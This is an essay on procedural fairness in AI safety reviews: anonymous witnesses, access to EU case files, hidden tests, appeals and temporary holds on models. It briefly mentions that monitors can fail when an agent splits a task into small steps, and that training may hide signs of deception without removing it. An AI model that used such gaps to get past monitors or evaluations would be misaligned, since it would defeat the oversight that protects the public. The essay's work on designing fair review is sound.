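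AI developers' staff could use a similar system, run by a body that neither regulates nor employs them. The body could collect reports from several companies, question the people who sent them and publish the hazards without names. This would work well for a lesson such as "monitors of this design fail when an agent splits a task into small steps". It would protect individuals less well than NASA's system does, because thousands of pilots fly similar routes, while a training method may be known only to a team of eight. Staff may also have signed confidentiality agreements that forbid such reports, so developers would have to agree to exempt the reports.

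Anonymity in NASA's system is also easy to accept because the reports do not lead to findings against an airline. Nobody needs to cross-examine a pilot whose report only helps other pilots avoid a hazard. A safety review of a named developer often does lead to a finding against it, and the developer can then reasonably ask who provided the evidence.

### An anonymous witness against a developer

A developer that may face an adverse finding needs to know what it has supposedly done, when, and on what evidence. It does not always need to know who first told the assessor, unless the finding depends on believing that person. In *Kostovski v. the Netherlands* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights found that a man convicted of armed robbery largely on the word of anonymous witnesses had not had a fair trial. The court reasoned that a defendant who does not know who is accusing him may be unable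 to show that the accuser is prejudiced, hostile or unreliable. A safety review is not a criminal trial, but a developer could face the same difficulty if, for example, the unnamed source were an employee it had just refused to promote.

Removing a witness's name may not be enough to conceal their identity. In 1973 Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the European Commission documents that helped it prove the company had abused its dominant position. He asked the Commission not to reveal his identity. It later gave Roche edited copies of some of the documents, which enabled the company to identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. In *Adams v. Commission* (1985), the European Court of Justice held the Commission liable for half of the damage he suffered and assigned the other half to Adams, partly because he had not warned the Commission that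 the documents could identify him. An assessor should therefore ask a witness which details could identify them before showing anything to the developer.

Corroboration can resolve the conflict when the other evidence would support the finding by itself. If the engineer's remark about the monitor leads Apollo to the logs, the logs become the evidence, and OpenAI can inspect them, explain them or show that they are wrong without knowing about the engineer. The assessor can test this by deleting the witness's statement from the draft and asking whether they would still reach the same conclusion with the same confidence.

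Evidence that merely fits the witness's story does not pass this test. A calendar entry may confirm that a meeting took place, but not that a manager told staff there to hide a test result. Several witnesses are better than one if each was at the meeting, but they add very little if they all heard the story from the same colleague. An assessor that calls such secondhand witnesses "multiple sources" will mislead readers and the developer.

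If an anonymous allegation lacks enough corroboration, the assessor should tell the witness that it will leave the allegation out of its findings unless the witness agrees to be named, perhaps only to the developer's outside lawyers under restricted disclosure. The assessor can still use the allegation to decide where to look next, and can raise the subject privately with the developer if this would not expose the witness. The amount of corroboration needed should depend on the consequences. An anonymous remark is enough reason to suggest that a developer check its monitors, but it is a poor basis for a published accusation and should never be the decisive evidence for a fine.

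This standard will sometimes let a developer escape a true allegation, most often when only two or three people witnessed the event and all of them are afraid. This harms the public, but accepting weaker proof would be a bad way to reduce the harm. Requiring developers to preserve the logs, messages and minutes that assessors may need would be better, because fewer findings would then depend on witnesses' willingness to speak.

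## Access to the review file

Preserved logs and messages help a developer only if it can see how the reviewing body interpreted them. The review file contains everything the body gathered or produced, including evidence from other people. A developer that cannot read any of the file can deny a finding but can rarely show why it is wrong.

The European Commission blocked the delivery company UPS from buying a rival, TNT, after concluding that the deal would hurt competition in 15 countries, as Courthouse News reported. Part of the Commission's evidence was an econometric model, a statistical estimate of how prices depend on the number and size of competitors. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2019), the final version of the model differed considerably from the one the Commission had shown UPS, and UPS had no chance to comment on the changes. A lower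 EU court annulled the decision for this reason in 2017, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment two years later. UPS did not have to prove that the final model's result was wrong to have the decision annulled.

Tests of AI models raise the same problem, because a result can depend on choices that the score does not show. A developer that learns only that its model failed cannot tell whether the assessor ran the right version, gave it enough time or marked a refusal as a dangerous answer.

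### Four levels of access

Suppose the Commission accuses a developer of failing to report a serious incident, and the main evidence is a log from one of the developer's business customers.

| Level of access | What the developer's side receives | What it can dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Gist | A short account: a customer's records show that the model deleted data on 3 March, and the developer did not report it | Whether it made a report |
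| Redacted documents | The log, without the customer's name or commercial details | Also which version of the model ran and what it did |
| Restricted disclosure | The whole log, but only for named outside lawyers and experts | Also whether the customer's own software caused the deletion |
| Full file | Every document, open to the developer's own staff | Also anything that only the developer's engineers would notice |

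Restricted disclosure reveals more than redacted documents do, but to people who know the developer's systems less well, so a reviewing body can sensibly use both. It can seldom give the developer's staff the full file, because the customer may also be a competitor and the documents may identify employees who spoke to the assessors.

### What Article 8 gives a developer

Under Article 8 of Regulation 2026/1755, the developer receives redacted documents and its outside advisers receive unredacted ones. The European Commission opens the file only on request, and only after sending the developer its preliminary findings. Until then, the developer must answer questions and provide access to its model without knowing what others have said about it. The delay has a reasonable purpose, since early access could reveal which customers had complained while the Commission was still questioning them.

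Once it has access to the file, the developer receives every document that the preliminary findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information redacted under Article 9. It does not automatically receive documents that the Commission read but did not mention, even if they would help the developer's defence.

Only the outside advisers are likely to find such a document. The default rule gives them everything on the file without redactions, under terms that the Commission sets in a decision. These advisers are lawyers, economists and technical experts. The developer must name them in advance, their number is limited, and none may be employees of the developer. The Commission can send them the documents electronically or have them read some or all of them at its premises.

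The advisers may not pass a document or its content to anyone who has not signed the terms, including their own client. They may use the documents only in the same proceedings or in related ones under the AI Act. Article 8 does not bar advisers from taking a job with the developer or a competitor, but those who do so during the investigation, or within three years of its end, must tell the Commission and assure it that they no longer have access to the documents.

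The advisers have one week from receiving access to request a non-confidential version of a document to show their client, or permission to bring in more outside advisers. The Commission agrees only in exceptional cases, when the developer could not otherwise properly exercise its right to be heard. It then asks whoever supplied the document to consent, and if the supplier refuses, the Commission sets the terms itself. With a file of 3,000 documents, four advisers splitting the work would each have to read more than 100 a day for seven days before they could know what to request.

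In exceptional circumstances, the Commission may withhold all or part of a document even from the outside advisers. It must first conclude that the likely harm to the supplier outweighs the importance of the full document for the developer's right to be heard. The Commission may also provide redacted documents to avoid disproportionate delay or administrative burden, and Article 8 does not limit this power to exceptional cases. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the draft provided that the Commission "may" grant the wider access. The final text uses "shall", but a busy Commission could still provide redacted documents quite often.

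Internal documents of the Commission, its scientific panel and national authorities stay closed even to the outside advisers. Article 8 makes an exception for information the Commission needs to prove an infringement, but no explicit one for information that would clear the developer. EU competition law is fairer on this point because confidentiality does not bar disclosure of evidence that could exonerate a company, according to the European Union's *Access to the case file and protection of confidential information* (2019). A developer in an AI case would have to base the same argument on its right to be heard.

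### Adverse evaluations without a fine

Article 8 applies only once the Commission has sent preliminary findings in proceedings that could lead to a fine. Without reaching that stage, the Commission might respond to a poor evaluation by asking the developer to improve its safeguards, or by using its urgent power to keep the model off the market before it opens proceedings. Article 8 does not give the developer access to the file in either case.

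The right to one's own file under Article 41 of the EU Charter partly fills this gap, because it applies whether or not a fine is possible. But the Charter does not specify how or when the Commission should grant access, so the developer would have to argue for something like restricted disclosure.

Article 94 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, extends the procedural rights in Article 18 of an EU regulation on product safety checks to providers of general-purpose AI models. These include a right to be heard, as CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, points out. It complained that the draft rules on urgent measures did not mention this right, and the final rules do not mention it either. Article 94 does not depend on a possible fine, so a developer can reasonably argue that the right applies despite the omission. However, the right is of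 little use if the developer cannot see the material it needs to respond to.

Anyone can also request EU documents under the general law on public access. The European Commission treats this right as separate from access to the file, with its own criteria and exceptions. Public access is a poor substitute, because a document that is safe to make public probably will not contain a customer's log or the questions in a safety test.

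### Where restricted disclosure comes from

The Commission had long used restricted disclosure in competition cases, where the evidence against one company often comes from its rivals. A company can see the file once it receives a statement of objections, which serves the same purpose as preliminary findings. It normally gets an index of the whole file and access to everything in it except the Commission's internal documents and others' confidential information.

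Redacting a very large file takes a long time, and a redacted set of prices may be useless to a statistician. In such cases the Commission has used data rooms, which limit who may read the material and what they may do with it. The European Commission's *Data rooms and confidentiality rings* calls the data room "an exceptional tool". It suits the figures behind an econometric model, which only specialists can check. The Commission published guidance on data rooms in June 2015, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *DG Competition publishes best practices on disclosure of information in data rooms*. In a confidentiality ring, the supplier of the documents and the company under investigation agree between themselves who may read them, and the company must give up its right to get them from the Commission.

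Restricted disclosure then became the standard method under the Digital Markets Act, the EU law on the largest online platforms. Article 8 of the European Commission's procedural rules for the Act, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/814* (2023), is nearly identical to the one for AI. The Commission substantially rewrote the access rules after publishing a draft in December 2022, according to Linklaters' *The final implementing regulation has been adopted*. Under the new method, a company's staff automatically see fewer documents than in an ordinary competition case, and its outside advisers see more. The Commission also saves time because it does not have to redact a copy of everything.

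Regulation 2026/1755 does not mention a Hearing Officer, a safeguard that competition cases have had since 1982. The Hearing Officer is independent of the department that runs the investigation and settles disputes over access. A supplier can go to court at once if the Hearing Officer decides to disclose its secrets, but a company refused access can only raise the refusal in an appeal against the final decision. Under the AI regulation's terms, the Commission rules on disputes about a file that it compiled itself. Letting the Hearing Officer decide these disputes too would be a simple improvement.

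### Special advocates and the gist

The same problem is harder in terrorism cases. British ministers could once impose control orders, which restricted what suspects could do without a criminal conviction. When ministers relied on secret evidence, the court heard it without the suspect or the suspect's own lawyers. A special advocate, a lawyer allowed to see the evidence, represented the suspect's interests instead. As the judge Sir Anthony Clarke explained in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AHK and Others* (2009), special advocates take instructions only before they see the secret material, so they cannot ask the suspect to explain it.

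In *A v United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights said that a special advocate could not do the job "in any useful way" unless the suspect knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions (quoted in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AS*). The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this to control orders in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009). According to UKSC Blog's *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF and others*, all nine judges agreed that the suspect need not receive every detail or all the supporting evidence, but that the hearing is unfair if the government discloses only general assertions and its case depends solely or decisively on secret material.

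The allegation "you have helped extremists" would be too general to answer, while "you gave money to a named man in Leeds on 4 May" would let an innocent suspect prove that they were somewhere else. Similarly, a developer cannot answer the statement that its model "poses an unacceptable biological risk", but it can start to reply if it knows which version the assessor tested, what kind of help the assessor tested it for, and what the result was.

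The gist rule protects people whose freedom is at stake, and a court might require less for a company that faces a fine. The rule is still a sensible minimum for a safety review, including one under contract, because a reviewing body can nearly always write a useful gist without revealing a secret. But a gist does not guarantee an effective defence. Nearly eight months after the ruling, three special advocates, two of whom had acted in the case, told a parliamentary committee about the difficulties of their work. *Control Orders* (Worthington, 2010) reproduces their evidence.

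A developer under Article 8 is in a better position than these suspects were. It chooses its own advisers and normally gets redacted copies of the main documents. It can also keep talking to its advisers after they have read the file, as long as the advisers do not reveal its contents.

### Lawyers who cannot consult their client

Even with these advantages, outside advisers may be unable to rebut evidence that they cannot discuss with their client. In the example of the deleted data, the customer's log might contain an error message that the advisers do not recognize. An engineer at the developer might know that it appears only when a customer has switched off a safeguard. But if the message is confidential, the advisers cannot show it to her, and they may not know enough to ask the right question without revealing it.

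Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, discussed this difficulty with lawyers, economists and company counsel in November 2016. According to its summary, CMA (2016), participants thought it important that companies could instruct their advisers effectively about the material. Some suggested admitting the company's own lawyers, or even its business staff, when outside advisers could not do the work alone. Others warned that a company lawyer who had read rivals' data might be unable to advise on future cases. Another proposal was to let advisers take interim reports out of the data room so they could discuss the main issues with their client before writing the final reply.

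Interim reports would suit AI reviews particularly well. The advisers could write down their technical questions, and the Commission could remove anything confidential before the developer's engineers answered them. The Commission could probably permit this in its terms of disclosure. Admitting the engineers themselves would be harder, because Article 8 lets the advisers ask for more outside experts but not for the developer's own staff.

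Companies also worry about giving others too much access. CCIA Europe said that the draft of Article 8 would expose source code and other sensitive trade secrets to third parties, and asked to limit access to those who needed to know. It also asked for stronger rights of defence in the same document. These requests are partly compatible, since a company may be under investigation in one case and supply evidence in another. But a rule that limits what outside advisers may read about a rival will also limit what a developer's own advisers may read.

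### Keeping tests hidden from the developer

In a competition case, the supplier of a document mainly fears that a rival will copy its secrets. With a hidden safety test, the greater danger is that the developer will train its next model on the questions, which would spoil the test.

An engineer who has seen the test questions can spoil them without intending to cheat, for instance by adding similar ones to the model's safety training. Training can also spoil methods of detecting misbehaviour. If a developer knows which signs of deception an assessor looks for, training the model against those signs may remove them without removing the deception.

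Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- The developer promises not to view, keep or train on the questions or the model's answers without the assessor's explicit consent.
- The assessor runs the test in a secure environment where the developer can neither watch nor influence it.
- The assessor adds canary data, distinctive text that can later show whether a model has trained on the test.
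- The assessor records the questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results.

The promise matters most in reviews under contract, because the developer usually runs the model on its own computers and could read the questions as they arrive. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the developer has kept the promise. A secure environment would make it less important, but Brundage and colleagues cite only one trial with AI models, which involved Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute and used only small systems not in commercial use. Canary data can reveal that a developer copied a whole file into its training data, but not that its engineers wrote new questions from memory.

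Recording the criteria in advance mainly protects the developer, because it prevents an assessor from choosing the pass mark after seeing the score. A reviewing body can disclose the pass mark without disclosing any questions. CCIA Europe also favoured controlled test environments as an alternative to the Commission's power to have a developer switch off its logging.

The full audit report that Brundage and colleagues would give to the developer's board should still leave out a hidden test's questions and answer key. Their proposal allows this because it limits detailed documentation to what would not compromise the audit. They also want other auditors with the unredacted report to be able to reproduce the main steps, except for techniques unique to the original auditor. Having another auditor repeat the work gives the developer an independent check on the result without showing its engineers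 the questions.

The Commission might try to withhold a hidden test from the outside experts as well. Article 8 excludes confidential information and internal documents of the Commission and its scientific panel. Since the Commission may appoint panel members to evaluate a model, it could claim that a test written by those members falls within the exclusion. This argument is weak if the test result is the main evidence against the developer, because internal documents in competition cases are by definition neither incriminating nor exculpatory. The Commission also lost the UPS case after changing an important method without showing the company. Restricted disclosure would make a later annulment of the Commission's decision less likely.

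Article 8's rule on job changes does not protect a hidden test well enough, because an expert who has returned every document can still remember the questions. Experts who have seen a hidden test should agree not to work on the developer's safety training until the assessor has retired that test.

### A failed biology test

Suppose an independent expert tests a model for the Commission with 200 hidden requests for help with dangerous biology. Under rules fixed in advance, the model fails if it gives usable help more than 20 times. The expert counts 26 such answers, and the Commission sends the developer preliminary findings that could lead to a fine. The Commission could divide the information as follows.

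| Recipient | Receives | Does not receive |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's managers and engineers | The model version, settings and dates; the broad type of request; the marking rules and pass mark; the score; a few sample requests written for this purpose | The real requests, the model's answers, the answer key |
| The developer's outside experts | Everything, at the Commission's premises, and a chance to rerun the test on the same version | Copies to take away |
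| The public | The model version, the kind of risk, who ran the test, the result and its uncertainty, and whether the developer disputes it | Anything that would help an attacker or help a developer prepare for the test |

The managers do not see the model's answers, because an answer often reveals the question, but they can still use the settings and the score to challenge the test. The settings may show that the expert tested an old version, or ran the model without a safeguard that every customer has. The score of 26 out of 200 is 13%, but if the requests are a random sample of what attackers might ask, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 18%. The managers can argue that the test has not clearly shown a rate above 10%, and the Commission can reply that the rate may equally well be much higher than 13%.

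The outside experts read the 26 answers and notice that four stop mid-sentence. Without mentioning any request, they ask the developer's engineers what happens when a safeguard blocks an answer. The engineers explain that it cuts the answer off and that the customer sees none of it. The experts also find mistakes in five other answers that they think make the help useless. If the Commission accepts all nine objections, the count falls to 17 and the model passes.

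The developer's experts have no reason to look for dangerous answers that the expert missed, so the Commission should have someone check the other 174 answers. If that person finds two more dangerous ones, the total is 19 and the model still passes, whereas finding four would bring the total to 21 and keep it above the limit. The Commission can tell the managers how many marks changed and why, so they can follow the whole dispute without reading any of the requests.

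The five answers with mistakes are the hardest to settle, since a skilled attacker might correct an error that would stop a beginner. The Commission could give them to a biologist employed by neither side, without saying which side had given which marks. If the biologist agrees that only two are useless, the total is 22 and the model fails. The developer would then have lost, but only after its own experts had seen the full evidence and had the chance to argue the question.

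## Replying to findings and appealing against them

A developer that has seen the evidence and still disagrees with a finding has four possible remedies. It can ask the assessor to correct a fact in the draft, publish a reply beside the finding, have other people make the judgement again, or ask a court whether the reviewing body acted lawfully. Suppose a draft contains this sentence: "The shutdown control failed in 12 of 80 trials, so the company should not release the model."

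| Remedy | Who decides | What it can change | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of the draft | The assessor | "12 of 80" becomes "9 of 80" if three trials merely crashed | The assessor's opinion that nine failures are too many |
| Published reply | The developer, for its own words | Readers learn that the developer has since repaired the control | The finding itself |
| New judgement | Assessors who did not work on the first review | The advice against release | The time the developer has already lost |
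| Court review | Judges | Whether the decision stands, if the reviewing body hid evidence or gave no reasons | Usually, whether the model is safe enough |

The published reply is the easiest of these rights to grant because it does not limit the assessor's powers. But it can mislead readers if the developer has also redacted the report. The developer could remove the assessor's evidence as confidential and then write that the finding lacks support. The contract should let the assessor answer any reply that relies on confidential facts or on gaps the developer created.

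### Correcting a draft without stalling the report

The procedural safeguards that Brundage and colleagues propose mostly concern the draft report. The company could correct and answer it at set points, but the auditors would control these exchanges so that the company could not steer the result. Disputes over redactions would go to arbitration, or to a standard-setting body once one exists.

Correcting a mistake in an assessor's findings is different from fixing a problem the assessor found. When researchers audited the hiring software of a company called pymetrics in 2020, they agreed to give it 30 days to address any negative findings before they published. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents this as accountability done well, because the company could improve its software before facing public criticism. Readers still need to know what the auditors originally found. An AI developer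 that repairs a shutdown control within 30 days deserves credit, but a customer may also want to know that the company had been about to release the model without noticing the fault.

In the early 1970s, British government inspectors reported that the publisher Robert Maxwell was unfit to run a public company. He sued them for treating him unfairly and lost. The Court of Appeal held in 1974 that the inspectors had to give him a fair chance to answer the allegations, but did not have to show him their provisional conclusions. British public inquiries nevertheless began sending criticised people the relevant draft passages as a precaution. Lawyers call this practice Maxwellisation, and it can take a long time.

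In January 2015, Sir John Chilcot, chairman of the Iraq war inquiry set up in 2009, told the prime minister that individuals were responding to provisional criticism, a process known as Maxwellisation. He was still waiting for the last replies in late August, and the report came out in July 2016. Maxwellisation was only one cause of the delay, since the inquiry also had to negotiate the release of secret documents. But seven months of waiting for replies would be too long for a review of an AI model, because the developer might have replaced the model by then.

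Most of this delay is avoidable. Each recipient could get only the passages that criticise it, with ten working days to reply, and the assessor could publish on the planned date even if a reply is late. A review of Maxwellisation for the House of Commons Treasury Committee in 2016 concluded that fairness does not always require sending a draft, provided the person has had a proper chance to answer the criticism at some stage. An assessor who put every serious allegation to the developer's engineers during the review would have much less to send at the end.

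A correct finding may still need updating. Brundage and colleagues want findings to state the assumptions they depend on and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold, because a change to a model can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. A developer that has repaired its shutdown control could then ask for a new test without claiming that the first one was wrong.

### Twenty-one days and fifty pages

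When a fine is possible, Article 7 of Regulation 2026/1755 gives the developer a legal right to comment. The European Commission sets a deadline of at least 21 days for the written reply and may ignore anything that arrives late. The developer can ask for more time before the deadline passes but must justify the request, and the Commission considers whether an extension would harm the investigation.

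The reply may not exceed 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, a total of 235,000 characters. Annexes do not count towards this limit if they only supply evidence and are proportionate in number and length. A developer can therefore attach its test logs, but it cannot move ten pages of legal argument into an annex. Fifty pages should be ample for a dispute about one late incident report, but may be tight if the Commission alleges failures in the training, testing and security of several models.

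The draft regulation had allowed only 14 days. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases, which it said matched EU competition law. It also asked the Commission to waive the 50-page limit on a well-reasoned request. The Commission moved halfway to four weeks and kept the page limit without a waiver.

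Twenty-one days is a short time to rerun experiments on a large model, and the developer may lose some of it before it can start. The developer gets access to the file only after the preliminary findings arrive, and Article 7 does not delay the start of the 21 days until the documents are available. If the Commission opens the file on the sixth day, the developer has 15 days left. It would be fairer to start the 21 days when the outside advisers can read the file. Until the rule changes, late access is a strong reason for an extension.

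Article 7 also provides only for written observations, whereas a company in a competition case can ask for an oral hearing. A hearing would be useful when the dispute is about how a safeguard works, since officials could question the engineer who built it instead of reading a lawyer's summary.

The Commission must close the proceedings by a decision if the reply persuades it that there are no grounds for a fine. If the case began with a complaint from a business that builds on the developer's model, that business can comment before the Commission closes the proceedings. The Commission can later reopen the case if, for example, it relied on misleading information or the model's systemic risks change significantly. CCIA Europe objected that this leaves companies permanently uncertain. A model can change enough in a year to justify some uncertainty, but the developer should not have to answer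 the same allegation twice on the same evidence.

In July 2026, the European Union added rules to the AI Act for some AI systems, such as a chatbot whose maker also developed the underlying model. Under these rules, the preliminary findings must explain what measures the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, is considering. A company can then argue, before the office orders it to withdraw the product, that a warning screen would solve the problem. Neither Article 101 of the Act nor Regulation 2026/1755 requires such an explanation in cases about models. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reported that the Commission was consulting on the detailed procedure for systems until 9 November and planned to adopt it by the end of the year.

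### What the EU courts can change

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, the Court of Justice of the European Union can review every decision the Commission takes under the AI Act. A developer would normally begin in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. The judges can annul a decision if the Commission lacked the power to make it, broke an important procedural rule or misapplied the law. They are more reluctant to replace the Commission's view of a complex technical question with their own, so a developer has a better chance arguing that it was not shown the test than that the experts overestimated the risk.

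Fines get a fuller review. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Court has unlimited jurisdiction over the fine and may cancel, reduce or increase it. A company that appeals a €50 million fine could therefore end up paying €60 million.

A court can also annul an order because the Commission explained it badly. On 4 June 2020 the Court of Justice annulled orders that made Hungary suspend certain measures while the Commission investigated them as possible state aid. Lexxion's *The Commission Must Act in Accordance with the Principle of Proportionality* explains that the Commission had not properly justified the orders. State aid law differs from the AI Act in many ways, but the case suggests that even a provisional order needs adequate reasons.

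Winning in court may come too late to help, because a lawsuit does not suspend the decision it challenges. Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets this rule, but lets the Court order a suspension if it thinks the circumstances require one (European Union, 2016). The applicant generally has to show a plausible case and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm, and the judge then weighs the interests on both sides. Financial loss does not usually count as irreparable, because it can be repaid.

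Lexgo's *EU General Court suspends state aid recovery* describes a suspension granted to a Spanish club facing repayment of about €4.1 million in state aid. An article in the *Common Market Law Review*, *The availability of interim measures before the General Court*, calls suspension an exception with strict conditions, but finds that the courts have recently interpreted them more flexibly. A start-up facing bankruptcy from a six-month hold might well meet those conditions, but a large developer that would lose only revenue probably would not, especially if the Commission had credible evidence of danger to life.

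### Keeping a model off the market before any hearing

The Commission usually goes through several stages before restricting a model, starting with information requests. It sent such requests to model developers on 29 August 2026, in its first formal use of its powers over them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission may evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. The European Commission's *Article 93* then lets it request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A discussion with the developer beforehand is optional.

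Article 5(3) of Regulation 2026/1755 lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the Act. If a model appeared dangerous but its developer had followed every rule, the Commission would have to rely on Article 93 instead.

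CCIA Europe asked the Commission to delete this power. One of its arguments was that the AI Act and the product safety regulation allow interim measures only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot create new powers. The Commission can answer that Article 93 already covers models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said it can recall models "in extreme cases". But the provisions on which the Commission based its regulation authorise detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. An order made before those proceedings begin does not fit easily into either category. A developer could reasonably make this argument in court, but the result is hard to predict.

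The association's other complaint was that developers get no hearing, but Article 94 of the AI Act probably supplies one, through the rights in Article 18 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). Under Article 18, an authority must:

- state the exact grounds for its measure;
- tell the company promptly about the measure, the available remedies and their time limits;
- give the company at least 10 working days to be heard beforehand, unless urgency makes that impossible;
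- in an urgent case, hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

These rights address much of CCIA Europe's complaint, since even an urgent hold should lead to a hearing within days. Their weakness is that the Commission reviews its own order and "promptly" has no set time limit. Article 18 also has no provision for showing the company the evidence.

The case for acting first is strongest before a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. After publication, strangers may have thousands of copies, and no order can retrieve them. A hold before launch also disrupts fewer people than a recall, because no hospital or bank yet depends on the model. CCIA Europe itself noted that a measure against a model could affect many products built on it and might not work for open-source models. These are reasons to be cautious about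 late recalls, but they also strengthen the case for early holds.

But urgency seldom rules out every kind of hearing. If officials cannot wait ten working days, they may still be able to wait two, or at least spend an hour on the phone with the developer's safety team. The court in California that considered the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic found that a simple explanation could have cleared up the government's main misunderstanding. CCIA Europe proposed that the Commission should have to show a "direct and immediate" risk. This is a sensible test for dispensing with a prior hearing, but it may be too strict for the hold itself, because a model can be dangerous long before anyone knows when the harm will occur.

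### A second opinion on medicines and banks

The Commission must review an urgent hold, but it does not have to assign different people to the review. European medicines regulation comes closer to guaranteeing different reviewers. A company that disagrees with a European Medicines Agency committee's advice on whether a new medicine should go on sale can ask for a re-examination led by a different assessor. In 1994, Congress required American bank regulators to let banks appeal important examination findings to officials who do not report to whoever made the finding. These regulators include the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises many smaller banks.

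| | European medicines | FDIC, under its 2022 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Time to appeal | 15 days to give notice; 60 days from receiving the opinion to give detailed grounds | 60 days to ask the division director for a review; then 30 days to appeal to a committee |
| Who decides | The same committee, with a new lead assessor | First the director, then a committee of senior FDIC officials |
| Time to decide | 60 days from the detailed grounds | 45 days for the director; longer for the committee |
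| Evidence | The data available at the first opinion | The facts at the time of the examiner's finding |
| Effect in the meantime | The new medicine stays off the market | Supervisory action continues |

Re-examination can change the result. In July 2024 the medicines committee advised against lecanemab, a treatment for early Alzheimer's disease that can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. In November, after a re-examination, it supported the drug for a narrower group of patients at lower risk. By contrast, it rejected Albrioza, a treatment for motor neurone disease, in June 2023 and again after re-examination that October. Two cases are too few to show how often companies succeed. The lecanemab result suggests a useful option for AI, in which new assessors might allow a model for most customers while keeping a hold on its riskiest uses.

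Banks use their appeals much less. Julie Hill, an American law professor, found in a 2015 study that banks seldom appealed and that the agencies often deferred to their own examiners. A bank has to prove its case to other people in the examiners' own agency, and the examiners will be back for the next inspection. The 1994 law tells agencies to protect banks from retaliation, but a bank may accept a poor rating rather than rely on that protection.

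AI reviews should appoint a new lead assessor for each appeal, as medicines reviews do, and where possible should also give the vote to people who took no part in the first decision. With so few experts available, that may mean borrowing two or three from another country's institute. Medicines appeals are also restricted to old evidence, which stops a company from turning an appeal into a second application. That restriction makes sense for a drug whose trials take years, but it needs some adjustment for AI because a developer can repair a safeguard in a week. The appeal should decide whether the original finding was right, and a separate, faster test should decide whether the repair works.

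### A contested hold, day by day

The following timeline is invented but uses current European rules. The Commission fears that a new model could help people make biological weapons and that its developer skipped tests required by the AI Act.

| Date | Step | Can customers use the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 September 2027 | On launch day, the Commission orders a hold under Article 5(3) and states its grounds | No |
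| 8 September | The developer asks the General Court to annul the order and to suspend it in the meantime | No |
| 13 September | The Commission hears the developer, which says that a safeguard was missing in the test | No |
| 17 September | After a review, the Commission lets 40 companies with strict controls use the model | In part |
| 4 October | A judge refuses to suspend the rest of the hold, because the harm is financial | In part |
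| 8 November | Having opened proceedings, the Commission sends preliminary findings | In part |
| 29 November | Earliest possible deadline for the developer's reply | In part |
| 14 February 2028 | The Commission accepts that there was no infringement, closes the proceedings and lifts the hold | Yes |

If the Commission had heard the developer first, the ten working days would have ended on 20 September, and the hold could have begun on the 21st, after customers had used the model for 15 days. In a case about biological weapons, few people would prefer that delay to a hearing one week after the order.

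The later part of the timeline is more troubling, because at least part of a mistaken hold lasted 23 weeks although nobody missed a deadline. The reply due on 29 November could not have lifted it quickly, because Article 7 deals with the preliminary findings, not the interim measure. The regulation also sets no maximum length for a hold and does not say that a hold ends when the Commission closes the proceedings. In competition cases, interim measures apply for a specified period, and the Commission can renew them only as far as necessary. Article 5(3) should have the same limit. If a hold expired after 30 days unless officials gave fresh reasons to renew it, they would have to reconsider it while the larger case continued.

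### Should an appeal suspend the hold?

Suppose the developer could also appeal on 8 September to new assessors, who would decide on 8 October, and that it loses €3 million for each day of a full hold. The rule on whether an appeal suspends the hold determines who bears the harm of a mistake. If the hold stays in force and the finding is wrong, the developer loses €90 million by the time of the decision. If the hold is suspended and the finding is right, the people it was meant to protect are exposed to the risk for those 30 days.

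| | If the hold was a mistake | If the hold was justified |
|---|---|---|
| The appeal does not suspend the hold | The developer loses 32 days of sales, or €96 million | The public stays protected |
| The appeal suspends the hold | The developer loses two days of sales, or €6 million | The public faces the danger for 30 days |

If an appeal suspended a hold, every developer would also have a reason to appeal, however weak its case, because filing would give it a month of sales. The most dangerous models might well be the most valuable, since a model that can plan an attack on a computer network can also do a lot of ordinary work. If appeals do not suspend holds, weak appeals become less attractive, but the reviewing body has less reason to decide appeals quickly.

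A safety hold should, by default, stay in force during an appeal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this rule for a different kind of review, in which auditors would question a developer's researchers about work done largely by AI. If nobody understood the work well enough, the team would have to pause development and any release that depends on the work. The team could appeal to a review board, but the restrictions would stay in place until the board decided.

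This default puts the cost of mistakes on the developer, and European law makes that cost hard to recover. UPS won its case against the Commission over the econometric model, then claimed about €1.7 billion in damages. The General Court dismissed the claim in 2022. It accepted that the Commission had seriously breached UPS's rights, but not that the breach had caused the loss. A developer subject to a mistaken hold could face the same problem, because it would have to prove that a better procedure would have let it sell its AI model.

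There is a reasonable argument for compensating a developer that complied with the law and lost months of sales to a factual error it had pointed out immediately. The money should come from the EU's general budget, because officials might hesitate to stop a model that worried them if the AI Office had to pay from its own. If mistaken holds are rare, compensation would be a much smaller burden on the public than letting every contested model stay on sale.

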